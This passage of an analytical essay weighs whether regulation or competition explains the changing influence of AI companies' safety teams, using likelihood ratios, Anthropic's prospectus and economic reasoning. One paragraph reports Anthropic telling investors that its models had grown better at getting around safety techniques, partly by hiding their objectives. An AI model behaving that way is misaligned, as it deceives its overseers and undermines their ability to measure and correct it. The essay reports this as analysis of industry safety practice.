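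A listed company also has to explain a delay to shareholders. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could consider Anthropic too slow if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, even if Anthropic believed it had made the right decision.

But Anthropic was not desperate for money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog commentary on the prospectus, that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The nine-month net loss of $104 billion was mostly an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable. New shareholders can't easily force a launch either, since the share structure described before the sale gave the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

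While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic also paused some training and gave METR's evaluators nearly the same access as its own staff. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while pitching to investors. Both companies may have judged that investors feared another break-in more than a late product. If so, the need to raise capital can strengthen a safety team's influence as well as weaken it, and the date of a share sale is by itself a poor predictor of that influence.

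### Losses before the November 2024 election

The losses at OpenAI before the election count against weaker regulation as the main cause, because new rules still looked plausible when managers were refusing the Superalignment team computing power. The losses also fit a simple competition explanation less well than one might expect, because by most accounts the refusals became worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when GPT-4 still had about three months left at the top of the index. OpenAI may have anticipated its rivals' progress or needed the chips for its customers. But the timing best fits the crisis itself, which cost the team its most powerful ally.

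Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that same month and moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI products, which suggests it wanted to catch up with OpenAI. Internal conflict doesn't explain the breakup, and Meta wasn't short of money.

### A likelihood ratio for the end of Superalignment

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an event would have been under two explanations. Here the event, *E*, is that OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, within a year of founding it and while SB 1047 was advancing. Suppose *E* had a 10% chance if expected regulation is what drives a team's standing, and a 40% chance if competition and internal conflict drive it. Then

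P(*E*, given competition and conflict) ÷ P(*E*, given regulation) = 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4.

Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give competition and conflict a probability of 80%. Someone who had been 80% sure that regulation was the driver should now be 50% sure. These results depend heavily on the assumed 10% and 40%.

| View of the situation in May 2024 | Chance of *E* under regulation | Chance of *E* under competition and conflict | Ratio | Belief in competition and conflict, from even odds |
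|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers expected binding rules and thought every safety team would help | 5% | 40% | 8 | 89% |
| Starting assumption | 10% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Managers had stopped expecting a federal law | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Superalignment's work would not have helped OpenAI comply with any likely rule | 35% | 40% | 1.1 | 53% |

The last row is the most realistic, so Superalignment's end is much weaker evidence against the leverage argument than its fame suggests.

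The departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike add little to the case because they were part of the same episode as the closure. Once someone knows that OpenAI closed the team, its leaders' departures are not very surprising under either explanation. Treating the three events as independent, each with a ratio of 4, would give a combined ratio of 64 and wrongly raise belief in competition and conflict to 98%.

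The correct calculation uses the chance of each event given those already counted. Suppose that, given the closure, Sutskever's departure had a 60% chance under competition and conflict and a 50% chance under regulation, a ratio of 1.2. Suppose also that, given both of those events, Leike's departure had chances of 90% and 80%, a ratio of 1.125. The combined ratio is 4 × 1.2 × 1.125, or 5.4, and belief in competition and conflict rises only from 80% to 84%.

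### The reasons companies give

Companies mostly explain their decisions by citing competition and the models themselves. OpenAI justified its clause about rivals by pointing to the rivals' behavior, and Anthropic cited competitors and ambiguous test results among its reasons for dropping its promise to pause. Only Anthropic also blamed the lack of regulation.

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful additional source because investors can sue over a misleading one. Its bias differs from that of a blog post, since lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect the company. Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press account published by Boston 25 News.

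Competition features heavily in Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own research. The filing also supports the explanation based on changes in the models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A safety team that can't measure a danger will find it harder to persuade the company to delay a launch.

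Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". This is close to the leverage argument but weakens it in one respect, because Anthropic's safety team can help the company prepare for rules that follow a rival's accident but can't prevent them by being careful.

The reasons companies give for their decisions probably understate the role of regulation. A manager can say publicly that competitors forced the company to move faster, but would sound reckless admitting that he cut a test because he no longer feared the government. Companies also keep other motives private. A source told Axios that Greg Brockman was rebuilding OpenAI's leadership in 2026 to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. When OpenAI publicly explained that summer's executive departures, it mentioned a change of focus but no competitor.

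### Stricter law during the federal retreat

Legal duties on AI companies grew in Europe and California while federal ones shrank. If any binding rule were enough to strengthen safety teams, they should have gained standing. Companies did write longer frameworks as deadlines approached. But xAI reportedly let its safety team go, and OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, when the European and Californian duties were both in force.

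A defender of the leverage argument can answer that managers respond to penalties they expect to pay. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is tiny compared with $1.3 billion in weekly revenue. The European maximum of 3% of annual turnover is more serious, equal to about 11 days' sales, but the Commission could not impose it until August 2026. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that any binding rule strengthens safety staff, but not against the narrower claim that well-enforced rules would.

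### What happened when pressure returned

Caution clearly increased after July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training, and OpenAI held back a model. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow its releases and that it now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. It is less certain whether safety staff recovered their standing. OpenAI gave them shared authority to stop dangerous activity during a run, but it also fired three researchers in October.

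Incidents came before most of the new legal pressure, and OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face. A draft federal safety bill had existed since June, and the EU had set the date for its fines long before, but neither had led to a comparable pause. All the major pauses came before the midterm elections.

The elections have had little visible effect on the companies so far. Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, six days after the vote. OpenAI signed up its outside assessors after the vote, but according to thezvi, Altman had promised them in September in response to Anthropic's pledge. This suggests that competition can lead companies to promise more caution as well as less.

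Legislation in Congress may provide a better test in 2027 of whether regulation gives safety teams leverage. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and that Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models. Companies would need technical staff to meet those rules. If safety teams gained power as such a bill advanced, and no new incident had occurred in those months, regulation would be the more likely cause.

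The order of events doesn't rule out regulation as a cause in 2026. After the attack, executives could expect lawsuits and new statutes, so the incident may have changed their behavior partly by raising *p*. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a rare case where the two effects aren't mixed, since the company says no incident prompted it.

### Why a formal estimate fails

Economists often study a change in law with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed among companies the law affected, then subtract the change among similar companies it did not affect. If affected companies cut testing from six weeks to three while the others cut it from five to four, the estimated effect of the law is a two-week cut. The method assumes that without the change in law, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

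The federal retreat affected all five frontier companies, so there is no suitable comparison group. Mistral is subject to European law and Chinese developers to Chinese law, but they are not at the frontier, and they compete with the American companies and react to them. There is also no consistent measure of standing. The Future of Life Institute's index began in late 2024, after most of the momentum period had passed.

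Five companies would be too few to give a statistically significant result in any case. If the retreat had affected only two of them, the clearest possible result would be that those two had cut testing the most. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so this pattern would appear by chance one time in ten, which is too often to meet the usual standard of one in 20.

The effect of regulation is also hard to measure because companies may act before policy changes. The Republican platform and the veto of SB 1047 had given managers reason to adjust early. Suppose a company tested its models for six weeks in early 2024, cut this to four by October because managers expected Trump to win, and cut it to three after he did. A comparison that started in October would find a loss of one week, although politics had shortened testing by three.

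Comparing safety teams within one company would be more informative, since competition and investors put pressure on all of them, while SB 53 and the EU Code clearly require only some of their work. Researchers would need quarterly budgets for each team and would have to watch for managers moving people between teams or relabeling their work.

### When a rule binds every rival

Regulation and competition also work together, which is easy to miss when they are treated as rival explanations. Suppose extra tests would cause a three-week delay that costs a company $20 million in idle staff and equipment and $60 million in customers lost to faster rivals. If managers value the tests at $30 million for reasons unrelated to law, they will refuse to run them at a cost of $80 million. If a rule imposed the same delay on every rival, few customers would leave and the cost would fall to about $20 million.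 Managers would then want to run the tests even if there were no fine for skipping them.

In this example, the tests would also have gone ahead if no rival had been close. The refusal therefore required both strong competition and the absence of a common rule, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. If safety teams lost standing in this way, those who blame competition and those who blame the federal government can both be right.

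Anthropic's conduct fits this account. It brought in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and it probably loses few customers by doing so. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the rest of Dario Amodei's plan to slow down has to apply across the industry. Anthropic would lose customers if it carried out that part of the plan alone.

The rule would have to require similar precautions from everyone. SB 53 does not do this because each company writes its own framework. A federal law with common standards would remove more of the $60 million, but not all of it as long as Chinese developers are only months behind.
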